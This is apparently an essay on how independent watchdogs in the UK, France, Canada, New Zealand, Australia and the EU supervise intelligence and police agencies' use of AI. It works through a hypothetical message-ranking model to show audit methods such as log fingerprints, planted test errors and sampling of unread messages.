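Suppose an intelligence service starts using a language model to choose which intercepted messages its analysts read first. The judge who approved the interception may never hear about the model, because the warrant covers collecting the messages. A watchdog could discover the model at its next inspection and check whether it ranked important messages too low. A data protection authority could order the service to stop only if the law gave it jurisdiction. An ombudsperson would probably receive no complaint, since the people whose messages the model ranked would not know about it.

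A parliamentary committee might hear about the model in private, but its public reports can come very late. In *Intelligence and Security Committee Annual Report 2023 to 2025*, Starmer (2025) told the British Parliament on 15 December 2025 that the committee had published its report covering April 2023 to March 2025. A service that adopted the model in April 2023 could have used it for 32 months before the report came out.

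The AI Act partly merges two of the categories in the table. For high-risk police and border systems, each member state must appoint as market regulator either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. If the police developed the system themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises, and only regulatory staff with security clearance may read it. According to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, the government named it in 2025 as one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the Act where high-risk AI is concerned, and the CNIL expected further powers in 2026.

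### Judges, inspectors and part-time experts in the UK

In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), led by Brian Leveson, approves surveillance and inspects it. For the most intrusive powers, a minister's decision normally takes effect only after a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired judge, approves it. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), Leveson reduced the number of these commissioners from 15 to 13 in October 2024, and each now works 80 days a year. The office oversees about 600 public authorities, from GCHQ to local councils, and carried out 393 inspections in 2024.

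In 2024, the commissioners refused 13 of the roughly 7,200 applications that they had the power to refuse. They asked for more information in 93 cases and approved most of those afterwards. The figures do not show whether the refusal rate is low because agencies prepare their applications well or because the judges rarely challenge them.

Thirteen judges working 80 days a year each have 1,040 days in total. At the 2024 caseload, they could spend about 70 minutes on each application if they worked eight-hour days and did nothing else. That may be enough time to judge the case for tapping one suspect's phone, but it is not enough to test a model that searches millions of records.

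In 2024 IPCO also defined which uses of AI fall within its oversight. These include helping officials prepare warrant applications, analyse the data they collect, or decide what to keep, share and delete. The definition covers AI features in ordinary commercial software as well as purpose-built systems. Inspectors now use it when they ask agencies about AI.

IPCO has already had to consider how a model's purpose should affect whether an agency's use of data is approved. The government's draft guidance on the lighter procedure for less private datasets suggested that an agency's wanting data only to build and test machine learning models might be relevant. IPCO agreed, but said that a model's purpose could also count against using the lighter procedure. For example, an agency might use public location records to train a model that predicts traffic jams or one that identifies people who attend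 a mosque. A judge who asks what a model is for can influence it before anyone builds it, even though the law has no separate approval for AI.

The judges and inspectors can get technical advice from the Technology Advisory Panel. As of 2025, IPCO contracted the panel's six members for 20 days a year each, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. That totals 120 days, although the chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, says she works more than her 20. By comparison, inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 alone between March and September 2019, after the agency disclosed serious failures in how it stored data.

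The panel only advises, and the judges need not consult it or follow its advice. Computer Weekly understands that Leveson did not ask for its advice before approving a secret order in January 2025 concerning Apple's encrypted storage. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed. The panel has published [a guide to judging whether an AI system is proportionate], but much of its advice is too sensitive to release, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page.

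Critics say the panel is too close to the agencies. Three of the six members in 2025 were academics, and the others had worked in intelligence or the defence industry, including two former senior GCHQ officials, Daryl Burns and Karen Danesi. IPCO (2026) announced that both would leave the panel in 2026. Former insiders know where to look and what to ask, so excluding them would weaken the panel. The more serious problem is that the panel has never used its legal power to demand documents. Calder says the panel works through trust.

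MI5 has broken that trust more than once. It knew by 2016 that it was handling some data unlawfully, but it did not tell the home secretary or its supervisors. In June 2025 the BBC reported that IPCO had rewritten a critical report on MI5's handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent after MI5 gave it false information. IPCO said MI5 had misled it. Ministers can also withhold information from supervisors. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give Leveson some documents, the first such refusal by any authority he oversees. The government released them only in September 2024, after he had challenged the decision.

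None of these cases concerned AI, but an AI inspection would be at least as vulnerable to false assurances. If an agency says that analysts check every flag, an inspector who only interviews managers cannot tell whether this is true. The inspector needs to see the system's logs and sometimes run the system.

### Reviewing all of an agency's AI

New Zealand's Inspector-General, Brendan Horsley, reviewed the overall use of AI by the country's two intelligence agencies, the NZSIS (the security service) and the GCSB (signals intelligence). After surveying AI rules in 2024, he completed a classified report on the agencies themselves and published a short summary in June 2026.

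Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, found that both agencies had been cautious. Neither had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used AI to help staff and to speed up slow work, such as sorting large, messy datasets for analysts to examine. They had also set up a group of technical, legal and other specialists, whose tasks include writing a framework for AI risks and creating a central list of the systems in use. The framework was not ready when Horsley wrote his summary.

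The summary has no formal list of recommendations, but Horsley asked for improvements. He found guidance scattered across the agencies' document systems and wanted each tool to have one authoritative, current record that was easy to find. Some documents needed a better explanation of the risks, and the agencies told him they were filling gaps. He also wanted the agencies to build procedures that support independent supervision while they are still early in adopting AI. This could mean keeping old versions of a model so that an inspector can later rerun a disputed search.

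The finding that AI makes no decisions is reassuring, but AI can still influence them. A tool that sorts data affects what analysts read first and what they never read, such as the omitted message about the man's vegetable garden. Horsley's "impression" was that both agencies understood that people need to verify the outputs. His summary contains no error rates or tests of how well staff do this, so it is better evidence of the agencies' policies than of their accuracy.

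Australia's Inspector-General had reached similar conclusions in May 2024. Horsley (2024), in *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation*, reports that the six agencies the Inspector-General oversees mainly used AI to help analysts rather than to act autonomously. The review raised no concerns about legality or human rights. It recommended that the agencies keep refining their internal rules, make their AI easier to audit, and work with policymakers so that new AI laws would fit intelligence work without preventing it.

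Canada has started a broader review. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine national security work across the federal government, so it can compare how a spy service, a police force and a border agency use similar software. On 27 October 2025, it told ministers that it would examine how departments define, use and govern AI. The letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), went to the heads of the intelligence agencies and the federal police, and to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency. NSIRA listed the review (number 25-13) as in progress in December 2025.

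NSIRA has a legal right to see classified and legally privileged information, but not Cabinet confidences, which include records of discussions between ministers. It could therefore find out how an AI system works but not why ministers approved it. The letter says the review may include independent inspections of some technical systems, which would provide stronger evidence than policies and interviews.

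The agency was already trying out a more technical method. NSIRA's *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS)* (2025) announced a short review of one undisclosed activity at CSIS, Canada's domestic intelligence service. The review requires "direct or directed access" to technical systems, presumably meaning that reviewers either use the systems themselves or tell CSIS staff what to do with them.

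This method would suit some of the tools that CSIS has said it will try. *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security*, published by the privacy and freedom of information group FIPA, lists software to transcribe recordings, translate material and examine documents, as well as a chatbot-style tool. A reviewer with access could play a hundred recordings and count the mistakes in the transcripts. A chatbot would be harder to test because its answers depend on what analysts ask.

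### France approves each algorithm

French law requires approval for the algorithm itself. Since 2015 it has allowed intelligence services to use algorithms to look for faint signs of a threat in connection data, the kind of phone and internet records at issue in the 2020 CJEU case. They may do this to prevent terrorism and, until July 2028, to protect national defence and counter foreign interference.

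A French intelligence service first designs the algorithm with the CNCTR, an independent commission that monitors surveillance, and the GIC, an office under the prime minister. This takes about eighteen months, according to the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), the joint parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence policy. The CNCTR then gives an opinion, and the prime minister decides whether to authorise it. If the prime minister overrides an unfavourable opinion, the algorithm cannot start until the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, has ruled.

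The GIC runs the approved algorithm, so the intelligence service does not see the data the algorithm searches. When the algorithm flags something, the service must ask for a second authorisation before it can see the data behind the flag and identify the person. The CNCTR gives another opinion at this stage. The GIC immediately destroys the data that did not produce a flag.

Through the second approval, the CNCTR also learns how many flags each algorithm produces. If an algorithm that normally produces five flags a week suddenly produced 500, the commission could ask what had gone wrong before the service identified hundreds of people. To measure the algorithm's precision, it would also need to know how many of the flagged people turned out to be threats.

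The services have put eight algorithms into operation since 2017, and six are still running. The parliamentary delegation reports that not all of them have produced the expected results, but considers it too early to judge the method. It describes the algorithms as fixed instructions based on the services' experience, so they may not involve machine learning. Approving each program individually is practical for eight slowly designed programs, but would be much harder for hundreds of models that an agency retrains every month.

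In 2021 parliament allowed the algorithms to process full web addresses, or URLs. A URL can reveal what someone is reading or searching for. The address of a results page may contain the search terms, for instance "symptoms of depression". On 12 June 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, struck down the use of URLs because the law did not limit it enough. It also struck down a new provision that would have extended the algorithms to organised crime. The Journal officiel's *LOI no 2025-532 du 13 juin 2025* (2025) records that the president signed the rest of the law, which dealt with drug trafficking, the next day.

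The government tried again with a bill in April 2026. According to the Sénat's *Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (2026), the bill would allow the algorithms to use URLs that lead to material connected with a threat, that people are probably using for a threat, or that show technical signs of one, such as a known method of cyberattack. It would also allow the use of algorithms against serious organised crime until July 2029.

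In return, the bill would strengthen the CNCTR. The commission would have 30 days instead of 72 hours to assess a new algorithm, or 45 days if the algorithm used URLs. If the commission gave no opinion in time, the algorithm could not start until the Conseil d'État had ruled. The bill would also confirm that the CNCTR can see all the data the algorithms process, not just the data that triggered flags.

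The National Assembly wanted any major change a service made to an approved algorithm to go through the full procedure for new algorithms. The Senate's law committee removed this rule, saying it would cause confusion, and proposed giving the CNCTR seven days to examine renewals. The Assembly's version would be safer for machine learning, because retraining can change whom a model flags even if its purpose and inputs stay the same. The Senate was due to debate the bill from 2 June 2026.

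The parliamentary delegation and the Senate committee both supported the return of URLs. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Senator Muriel Jourda chaired both bodies and wrote the committee's opinion. The delegation had, however, examined the settings of some algorithms, which few parliamentarians elsewhere have done.

### Ordering Europol to delete data

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has stronger powers over Europol, the EU's police agency, than most watchdogs have over an intelligence service. Europol receives large datasets from national police forces and analyses them for links between suspects and crimes. The EDPS began an inquiry in 2019 and found that Europol was keeping data about many people without establishing whether they had any connection to crime. It reprimanded Europol in September 2020 but was not satisfied with the response.

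In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to sort new datasets within six months of receiving them and to delete data on anyone without an established link to crime. It gave Europol twelve months to do the same with the datasets it already held. The same power would let the EDPS take away data that an AI system needs, although this order did not concern a particular system.

In June 2022, EU legislators weakened the order by changing Europol's rules so that it could keep some large datasets for longer, including data it had already received. The EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the provisions on older data, but the court dismissed the case as inadmissible in September 2023. A supervisor with binding powers can therefore make an agency obey the law, but it cannot stop legislators from changing that law.

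### Gaps between supervisors

A national supervisor's powers usually end at the border, but data and software cross it easily. GCHQ receives intelligence reports from foreign partners that may contain confidential or legally privileged information. If GCHQ collected this information under its own warrant, it would have to notify a Judicial Commissioner or seek approval, but the law gives Leveson no such role for reports from partners. GCHQ voluntarily treats these reports the same way, but Leveson wants the government to make this a legal duty because an agency can abandon a voluntary practice.

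Foreign software raises a similar problem. If a New Zealand agency used a translation model from an allied agency, its staff might not understand how the model worked, as Horsley warned in 2024. Suppose the model often mistook jokes in one dialect for threats. Horsley could see the bad translations but would have no right to inspect the training data abroad. The foreign supervisor might be able to inspect that data but would not see the mistakes.

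Gaps also arise within a country. British intelligence agencies must normally report serious breaches of personal data to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, unless the breach also counts as an error under the Investigatory Powers Act. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) supervises those errors but cannot enforce data protection law. The two offices have had an information-sharing agreement since 2021, according to IPCO's *Policy Documents*. But IPCO says it is poorly placed to pass on such sensitive cases, so the Information Commissioner might never hear about them.

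A third British commissioner reviews police decisions to keep DNA and fingerprints for national security reasons. A system that combined fingerprints, intercepted messages and ordinary police files could therefore fall under three supervisors, each responsible for only part of it. The rules on biometrics will probably change after the 2026 King's Speech, according to the *Biometrics Commissioner’s valedictory report 2024 to 2025*.

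Watchdogs also struggle to hire technical staff. In 2023, a working group of oversight bodies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) reported that AI specialists are scarce, that private companies pay them more, and that some cannot get security clearance. The agencies may also influence whom a watchdog can hire. IPCO chose Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as its head of investigations, but dropped the appointment after MI5 objected to his work with privacy groups. A court later found that the Home Office had unfairly refused him clearance.

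IPCO is also short of money. Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.3 million, about 4% less than the year before, while MI5, MI6 and GCHQ together had £4.5 billion in 2024/25. IPCO has warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. The government could fund a bigger technical team if it wanted one. Ten full-time specialists at an assumed cost of £150,000 each would add £1.5 million, about a tenth of IPCO's budget. They would provide about 2,200 working days a year, compared with the panel's 120.

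Many surveillance laws, including New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act, do not mention AI. A New Zealand agency therefore needs a warrant only if the activity that the AI assists would otherwise be unlawful. Horsley explains that the warrant then authorises the intrusion, not the use of AI as such. If an agency switched from keyword searches to a machine-learning model to analyse messages it already held, it might not need a new warrant, even if the model revealed far more. Germany's Constitutional Court addressed this problem by treating automated analysis as a separate interference with people's rights.

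The working group also found no requirement for agencies to label intelligence that came from AI. An inspector might read a report about a suspect without realising that a model had produced its central claim. A label would be easy to add and would tell inspectors which reports to trace back to the original data.

### What the Five Eyes watchdogs discussed

The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC) brings together watchdogs and commissioners from the five countries. It met in London from 13 to 17 October 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*. The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ joined a discussion on the value of independent oversight.

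On the second day, members compared how they supervise AI. IPCO presented its definition of relevant AI, Australia's Inspector-General described its inquiry, and the New Zealand and Canadian watchdogs outlined their work. Members of the British technology panel led a discussion on large language models and how to assess proportionality while an AI system is in development.

Members also discussed information sharing between countries and how to work together more closely. IPCO and the Australian watchdog presented a case of interest to both and explained the legal difficulties of supervising such sharing. Another session covered open-source intelligence, which agencies gather from public material such as social media.

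The members agreed to keep sharing good practice on AI and gave specific tasks to staff networks, including one on technology. In the published summary, they announced no joint inspection and no right for one country's watchdog to see another's secrets. Sharing methods is still useful, since a test for biased translations could work in all five countries, but it would not let Horsley examine the foreign training data in the example above. The next meeting was due in Wellington in December 2026.

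### A new regulator or stronger watchdogs?

A government could improve supervision by strengthening its existing watchdogs or by creating an AI regulator with authority over secret systems. Saul has suggested such a regulator as one possible model.

A new regulator could examine the same software in a police force and an intelligence service and apply one standard to both. If it found that a face recognition product often failed in poor light, it could warn every agency that used the product, whereas separate watchdogs might each have to discover the fault. It could also offer technical specialists a career, which is difficult for an office with only a few technical jobs. At least at first, it would have no long relationship with the agencies to protect.

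Existing watchdogs have secure premises, staff with clearance and a legal right to see intelligence files. They also know the agencies' operations, and inspectors need that knowledge to judge whether a tool is accurate enough for its use. An error rate of 5% may be acceptable in a tool that helps analysts decide what to read first, but not in one that decides whom police will stop. A new regulator would take years to acquire this knowledge, and in the meantime agencies could exploit disputes over which body was responsible.

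The best argument against relying on existing watchdogs is that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office had legal access to MI5 and still accepted false information from it. But a new regulator that relied on briefings would be just as easy to mislead. Either body would need people who can inspect the AI systems themselves instead of depending on the agency's account.

Strengthening an independent watchdog is probably the better choice for countries that already have one. Governments should give it full-time technical staff, access to systems and logs, and the power to suspend a system. An AI regulator could still develop tests and lend specialists with security clearance. The problem is harder in countries without an independent watchdog, because the same government that tolerates no scrutiny of its intelligence service would appoint the new regulator.

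Agencies could reasonably object that a mistaken suspension might disable a useful system during an attack. The law could let an agency keep using a suspended system in an emergency if it applied to a judge within 24 hours, the same limit the AI Act sets for urgent face recognition. The agency would then have to explain to the judge why it needed the system, and the watchdog would have to show what was wrong with it.

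## How can a supervisor examine one system from proposal to withdrawal?

A supervisor with access to a secret AI system still has to know what to ask and how to check the answers. The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*, which the Technology Advisory Panel of the UK's IPCO published in April 2025, is a good starting point. It has 26 questions about four stages in the life of an AI model: concept, development, operation and "exploitation", which means what people and other systems do with the results. Nine more questions cover the model as a whole. The panel built on a framework from Janjeva, Calder and Oswald's *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023). Muffy Calder also chairs the panel. IPCO had listed no newer version of the aid by July 2026.

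The panel writes that its questions have "no correct or incorrect answers", and IPCO (2025) says in its spring newsletter that the aid does not replace the legal test of proportionality. Calder told Computer Weekly that she once hoped to measure intrusion mathematically but came to think that too much depends on context. That is a fair reason not to score intrusion, but a supervisor can measure error rates, and the aid has no questions about several of the best ways to do so: activity logs, testing reviewers with planted errors, and sampling the records that a model did not flag. It also doesn't cover how to withdraw a model.

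### A system that ranks intercepted messages

Suppose an intelligence agency has a warrant to intercept messages on routes that it believes a terrorist group uses. It collects 100,000 messages a day, mostly between people with no connection to the group, and has twelve analysts who each read for six hours a day. The agency proposes a machine learning model, the ranker, that would score every message by how likely it is to concern attack planning and flag the 2,000 highest-scoring messages each day. An analyst would have about two minutes to either reject each flag or send it to an investigator. The agency would store the other 98,000 messages unread and delete them after six months.

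### Assurances and evidence

The agency could answer most of the panel's questions in writing. For the development stage, the panel expects to find the information in the warrant papers and the model card, a document in which developers describe how they built and tested a model. If the agency bought the ranker, much of this information would come from the supplier. Suppliers may be reluctant to share everything relevant with a government customer, according to *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary on the British government's website.

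Such documents are assurances. They are often accurate, and every supervisor needs them, but they contain only what the agency or its supplier chose to report. A supervisor gathers evidence by selecting records from the system, testing it or watching analysts use it.

The case of MI5's neo-Nazi agent, known in court as Agent X, shows that an agency can give false assurances even under oath. MI5 testified that it had neither confirmed nor denied that he was an informant, but one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he was. In July 2026 a tribunal found that MI5 had repeatedly given "a false account", as Lawless reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026), and the home secretary promised to strengthen oversight. On 3 November the High Court ruled that MI5 and its staff would not face contempt proceedings, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency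 MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). The journalist could expose the false account because he had been part of the conversation, but usually no outsider knows enough about a secret AI system to correct an agency's description of it.

IPCO reports that panel members joined inspections at MI5, MI6, GCHQ and three law enforcement bodies in 2024. Calder told Computer Weekly that they can help an inspector "phrase the question, or indeed understand the answer". This makes it harder to put an inspector off with jargon, but the inspector still has to rely on the inspected body's assurance.

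### Is the ranker the right tool?

At the concept stage, the panel asks why AI suits the task better than another automated method, and why the past should be a good guide to future behaviour. The obvious alternative to the ranker is a list of keywords. A good answer would include a trial in which each method picks 2,000 messages from the same day and analysts read them without knowing which method chose them. If the keywords find 300 relevant messages and the ranker finds 340, the improvement may not justify training a model on years of private correspondence. The agency has a much stronger case if the keywords find only 90.

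The supervisor should also ask the agency to define in writing which messages count as relevant, with examples of those that don't. "Planning an attack" is fairly clear, but "extremism" could cover a student who praises a banned group, a journalist who arranges to interview a militant, or the organisers of a protest. The project should stop at this stage if the agency cannot describe its target without including lawful dissent, or if the simpler method works about as well.

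Another useful figure is the number of people whose messages analysts will read. IPCO (2025) is particularly interested in whether AI will increase the number of people whom authorities can investigate. Analysts who used to read 2,000 messages a day from 300 known suspects might, with the ranker, read the same number of messages from 1,500 people, five times as many.

### What did the model learn from?

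The agency would probably train the ranker on messages that analysts had already read, using their decisions as labels. These labels record what analysts found suspicious, which was not always dangerous. If a previous team reported every message that mentioned a certain mosque, the ranker would learn to rank such messages highly.

The panel asks how good the labels are, where the data came from and whether the agency could use less of it. The supervisor can test the labels by drawing 200 labelled messages at random and having two specialists relabel them without seeing the original decisions. If the specialists disagree with a third of the original labels, the agency should fix the training data before it builds anything.

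Janjeva and colleagues also ask whether anonymised or invented messages would do instead of real ones. They observe that agencies may need to keep training data longer than other data, for example to return to an earlier version of a model. An agency could therefore keep a message for years because it was once used as a training example, even if it would normally delete that message after six months. A good answer gives an end date for each dataset and a reason for it.

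An agency may argue that intruding on privacy during training will reduce intrusion later, because a better model sends fewer innocent messages to analysts. The panel invites this argument, and it can be right. Janjeva and colleagues recommend measuring whether the reduction happens. For the ranker, this means counting the irrelevant messages analysts read before and after the agency introduces it.

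The agency should not train on data if it cannot show where they came from or what legal authority it has to use them for training. Recording the problem in a risk register does not solve it. In a 2023 case about MI5's handling of data, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal said that describing unlawful failures as a "high legal risk" was not appropriate and did not excuse them.

### Does it work in every language?

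Overall accuracy can be high even when results for a small group are very poor. Suppose the agency tests the ranker on 1,000 messages known to be relevant and a large set of harmless ones.

| Language | Relevant messages tested | Relevant messages flagged | Share of harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 855 (95%) | 1.5% |
| Arabic | 80 | 60 (75%) | 3% |
| Somali | 20 | 10 (50%) | 6% |

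The ranker catches 92.5% of the relevant messages overall but only half of those in Somali. It is also four times as likely to flag a harmless message in Somali as one in English. Somali speakers would therefore lose more privacy, and the agency would get less security in return. The test included only 20 relevant Somali messages, so the true detection rate for Somali could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and the agency also needs a larger test.

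Native Somali speakers should collect or write the test messages. Messages translated from English would lack the slang, spelling and jokes that probably cause the errors.

Testing by religion or political opinion is harder, because the agency may not have this information and collecting it would be intrusive. The supervisor can instead write pairs of messages that differ in one detail. "Meet me at the mosque at eight and bring the tools" should get about the same score as the same sentence with "church" in place of "mosque". The supervisor could also compare a trip to a demonstration with a trip to a football match. If the scores differ consistently across a few hundred pairs, the agency has to explain why.

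If the ranker fails on Somali messages, the agency could still use it for English ones and choose Somali messages by another method until the model improves.

### What the log has to contain

Once the ranker is running, nearly every check depends on its log. For each message, the log should record the score, the version of the model, whether the message was among the top 2,000, who opened it and for how long, and what the analyst decided and why. It should also record every change to the settings. The panel asks who may change a model's settings and when, and a supervisor can use the log to check whether anyone else changed them.

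An agency that can edit its own log can remove embarrassing entries. To make such changes detectable, the system could send the supervisor digital fingerprints of that day's log and of the model in use each night. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprints reveal nothing about targets or methods, so the sensitive log can stay on the agency's premises. At the next inspection, the supervisor recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the ones received earlier to see whether anyone has changed the files.

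The supervisor should choose which entries to inspect. An inspector who can open records directly does not depend on an official to select them. IPCO has started to give inspectors remote access to some law enforcement records, and carried out its first remote inspection in early 2025.

Timings in the log help to answer the panel's question of whether people can inspect results as fast as the model produces them. Two minutes is probably enough for a short message in the analyst's own language. But if a manager raises the daily number of flags to 6,000 after an attack without adding staff, each analyst has only 43 seconds per message. If the log shows that analysts opened long conversations for four seconds, they can't have read them. A longer time doesn't prove that an analyst read the message, since she may have left it open while doing something else.

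### Are the analysts catching errors?

The supervisor can plant errors to run the kind of test that Langer and colleagues proposed. She writes harmless messages between invented people, gives them high scores and slips them into the analysts' queue. An analyst catches the error by rejecting the message. If the analyst confirms the message, the system removes it before it reaches an investigator.

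Suppose analysts reject 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time, runs from about 48% to 85%, so the analysts may be missing half the errors or only about one in seven. If they rejected 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%. The test can therefore assess the team over several months, but results from 20 planted messages would be very weak evidence about any one analyst and should not be used to decide her career.

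The supervisor must also plant some messages that do describe an attack, to expose analysts who reject everything. Analysts should know that planted messages exist but not when they will appear. Managers shouldn't know the timing either, since they could warn their staff.

The supervisor can use the rejection rate in the log as a separate check, but she first needs to know the ranker's precision. She draws 300 flagged messages at random and gives them to specialists who have not seen the analysts' decisions. If the specialists judge 51 to be relevant, the precision is 17%, with an interval from about 13% to 22%. Analysts who review carefully should then reject about 83% of flags, or 1,660 of the 2,000 each day. If they reject only 5%, they are rubber-stamping the flags and sending investigators 1,900 messages a day, at least 1,560 of them irrelevant.

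The precision figure must not come from the analysts' own decisions. If they confirm 95% of flags and the agency counts every confirmed flag as correct, it will report a precision of 95%. The CJEU's estimate that at least five in six passenger matches were wrong has a milder form of this weakness, because it is based on counting the matches that analysts rejected as wrong.

Comparing the two checks helps because analysts could also be rejecting the wrong messages. Analysts who reject 70% of the irrelevant flags and 10% of the relevant ones will reject about 60% of all flags. If they catch 70% of planted errors but their logged rejection rate is 5%, either the planted messages were much easier to spot than real errors or somebody had told the analysts about the test.

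### The messages that nobody reads

So far these checks cover only the 2,000 messages that the ranker passed to an analyst. Any threats it missed will be among the other 98,000, so the supervisor has to sample those too.

Suppose specialists read 300 unflagged messages, chosen at random, and find nothing relevant. If 1% of the unflagged messages were relevant, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The supervisor can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of unflagged messages are relevant. When a sample contains no relevant messages, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

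One per cent here is about 980 messages a day. The ranker finds 340 relevant messages a day (17% of 2,000), so despite this clean sample it could be missing almost three-quarters of all relevant messages. To show that it misses no more than 34 a day, specialists would have to read about 8,600 messages without finding a relevant one, which is as much work as all twelve analysts do in four days.

The audit would also mean reading 8,600 private messages, nearly all from innocent people. The panel asks whether human inspection is "minimal and feasible", because a person reading someone's messages is an intrusion as well as a safeguard. The practitioners and lawyers whom Janjeva and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much worse this is than a machine processing them. One thought it mattered that a machine's first selection does not come to any person's attention. Another argued that if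 you wouldn't let a human do something, you shouldn't let a computer do it. On either view, the audit needs its own limits. For example, the specialists could see messages without names and be forbidden to pass anything on unless it revealed a threat to life.

The supervisor can learn more from each message sampled by drawing more heavily on those most likely to be relevant. Messages that just missed the top 2,000 and messages in languages the ranker handles badly are more likely to be relevant than those at the very bottom. The supervisor can also plant test threats among the incoming messages to measure how often the ranker catches them, but this covers only the kinds of threat the supervisor can imagine. After a real plot comes to light, the supervisor can check how the ranker scored the plotters' messages, if the agency still has them.

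Even so, nobody can count missed threats reliably. If a man writes that he will "bring the cake on Saturday" and means a bomb, the specialists will probably take him literally. If they overlook 30% of the relevant messages they read, the upper limit from the clean sample rises from 1% to 1.4%. The data also omits plotters who use a different app.

Sampling unflagged messages can also improve the ranker's training data. The panel asks whether a model's results go back into its own training data without human intervention. The ranker's results affect its training data even when humans intervene, because analysts label only the messages it shows them. If the agency retrains it on those labels alone, it will never learn from the threats it missed. The labelled sample can supply some of those missing examples.

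### When should the supervisor stop it?

The supervisor and the agency should agree on the conditions for suspension before the ranker goes into use. Langer and colleagues warn that in hindsight an organisation could defend any form of human review as the best possible one, and the same is true of error rates. For the ranker, sensible conditions might be:

| What the supervisor finds | What should happen |
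|---|---|
| The log has gaps, or its fingerprint does not match | The agency suspends the ranker until it can explain the difference and logging works again |
| The model is not the approved version | The agency goes back to the approved version the same day |
| Analysts catch fewer than half of at least 100 planted errors | No flag goes to an investigator without a second, independent reading |
| Detection in one language falls below the agreed level | The agency stops using the ranker for that language |
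| Someone uses the ranker for a purpose outside the approval | That use stops at once, and the agency reviews every decision that came from it |

Normally, only a broken log or an unexplained change should stop the whole system, because the supervisor can then no longer tell how the system behaves. The other responses address a particular fault and leave the rest of the system running. A supervisor who can only make recommendations should still get the agency to accept these conditions in writing. If the agency later ignored them, it would be breaking its own rules, which is harder to justify to a minister or a judge than ignoring a recommendation.

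Supervisors should pay closest attention to changes of purpose. Suppose a minister who is worried about violent demonstrations asks the agency to find their organisers. Staff could retrain the ranker over a weekend with a few hundred new examples, while the name, the screens and the analysts stayed the same. The supervisor should treat the result as a new system, even if the agency calls it an update, and begin again with the concept questions.

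Agencies sometimes stop projects themselves. A law enforcement lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that the lawyer's organisation had ended some because it no longer expected them to achieve their aim. This is one person's account, but it suggests that reassessing proportionality midway through a project can have practical consequences.

### Withdrawal and deletion

Switching the ranker off does not remove what it has produced. Its scores may remain in case files, its flags may have put people on watchlists, and its results may have been used to train another model. Deleting the training messages does not remove what a model learned from them, so the agency has to delete the model as well.

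The supervisor should ask for a list of every copy of the model and its data, including backups and anything the supplier holds. She can then choose 50 records that the agency says it has deleted and watch someone search for them. Finding even one would disprove the agency's claim. If the search finds none, probably fewer than about 6% of the deleted records survived, but that could still be many records in a large deletion, which would need a bigger sample.

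Deleting everything immediately would be a mistake, because someone wrongly investigated might complain two years later, and a judge would then need to know how the ranker had scored their messages. The agency could keep one sealed copy of the model and the log for a fixed period, and staff could open it only with the supervisor's permission. The agency should also review any watchlist entry or open investigation that rests mainly on one of the ranker's flags.

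### When the supplier can change the model

If the agency replaces the ranker with a general-purpose language model that ranks, translates and summarises messages and answers analysts' questions, the same checks apply, but several become harder to carry out.

If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change it without the agency noticing. An update might improve the translations but also make the model more likely to avoid violent language, so that it leaves threats out of its summaries. The agency's earlier test results would then be for a model it no longer uses.

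Contracts can prevent some of this. Powell and Oswald (2024), who studied AI that British security bodies buy, suggest clauses that allow audits and spot checks, require the supplier to report faults, and preserve a copy of the system when it causes harm. They also suggest limits on how suppliers may use an agency's data to improve their products. For a language model, the agency should also insist on a fixed version, advance notice of any update, and time to repeat its tests before switching.

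Powell and Oswald's interviewees generally did not regard independent oversight bodies as integral to these checks, though some thought the idea deserved more consideration. But without the supervisor, the agency would be assessing its own work, a risk that Powell and Oswald recognise. The contract should therefore give the supervisor the same right to audit the supplier as the agency has.

The supervisor can also look for unannounced changes by sending the model the same few hundred test messages every day. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, one odd translation means little. But if the model caught 90% of the planted threats for months and catches 70% this week, something has probably changed.

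### When analysts can ask anything

The ranker had only one task, so the agency could test it. But an analyst can change a language model's purpose with one sentence, without retraining it. For example, the analyst can ask which suspect is most likely to own a van, and then which of them sympathises with a protest movement.

The log must therefore include every question and every answer. If twelve analysts each ask 50 questions a day on 22 working days a month, the log will contain 13,200 questions. Even if a random sample of 300 contains no improper questions, the full log could still contain about 130. The supervisor should also search for words such as "journalist" or "demonstration" and read the results. The agency can block some kinds of question, but an analyst may get round the block by rephrasing, so the supervisor should test whether rephrased questions get through.

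Tests have to use the kinds of requests analysts actually make, including vague and leading ones. "Summarise this conversation" and "Find the evidence that he is planning an attack" can produce quite different accounts of the same messages. If analysts mostly make the second request, a test that uses only the first will make the model look more balanced than it is in practice.

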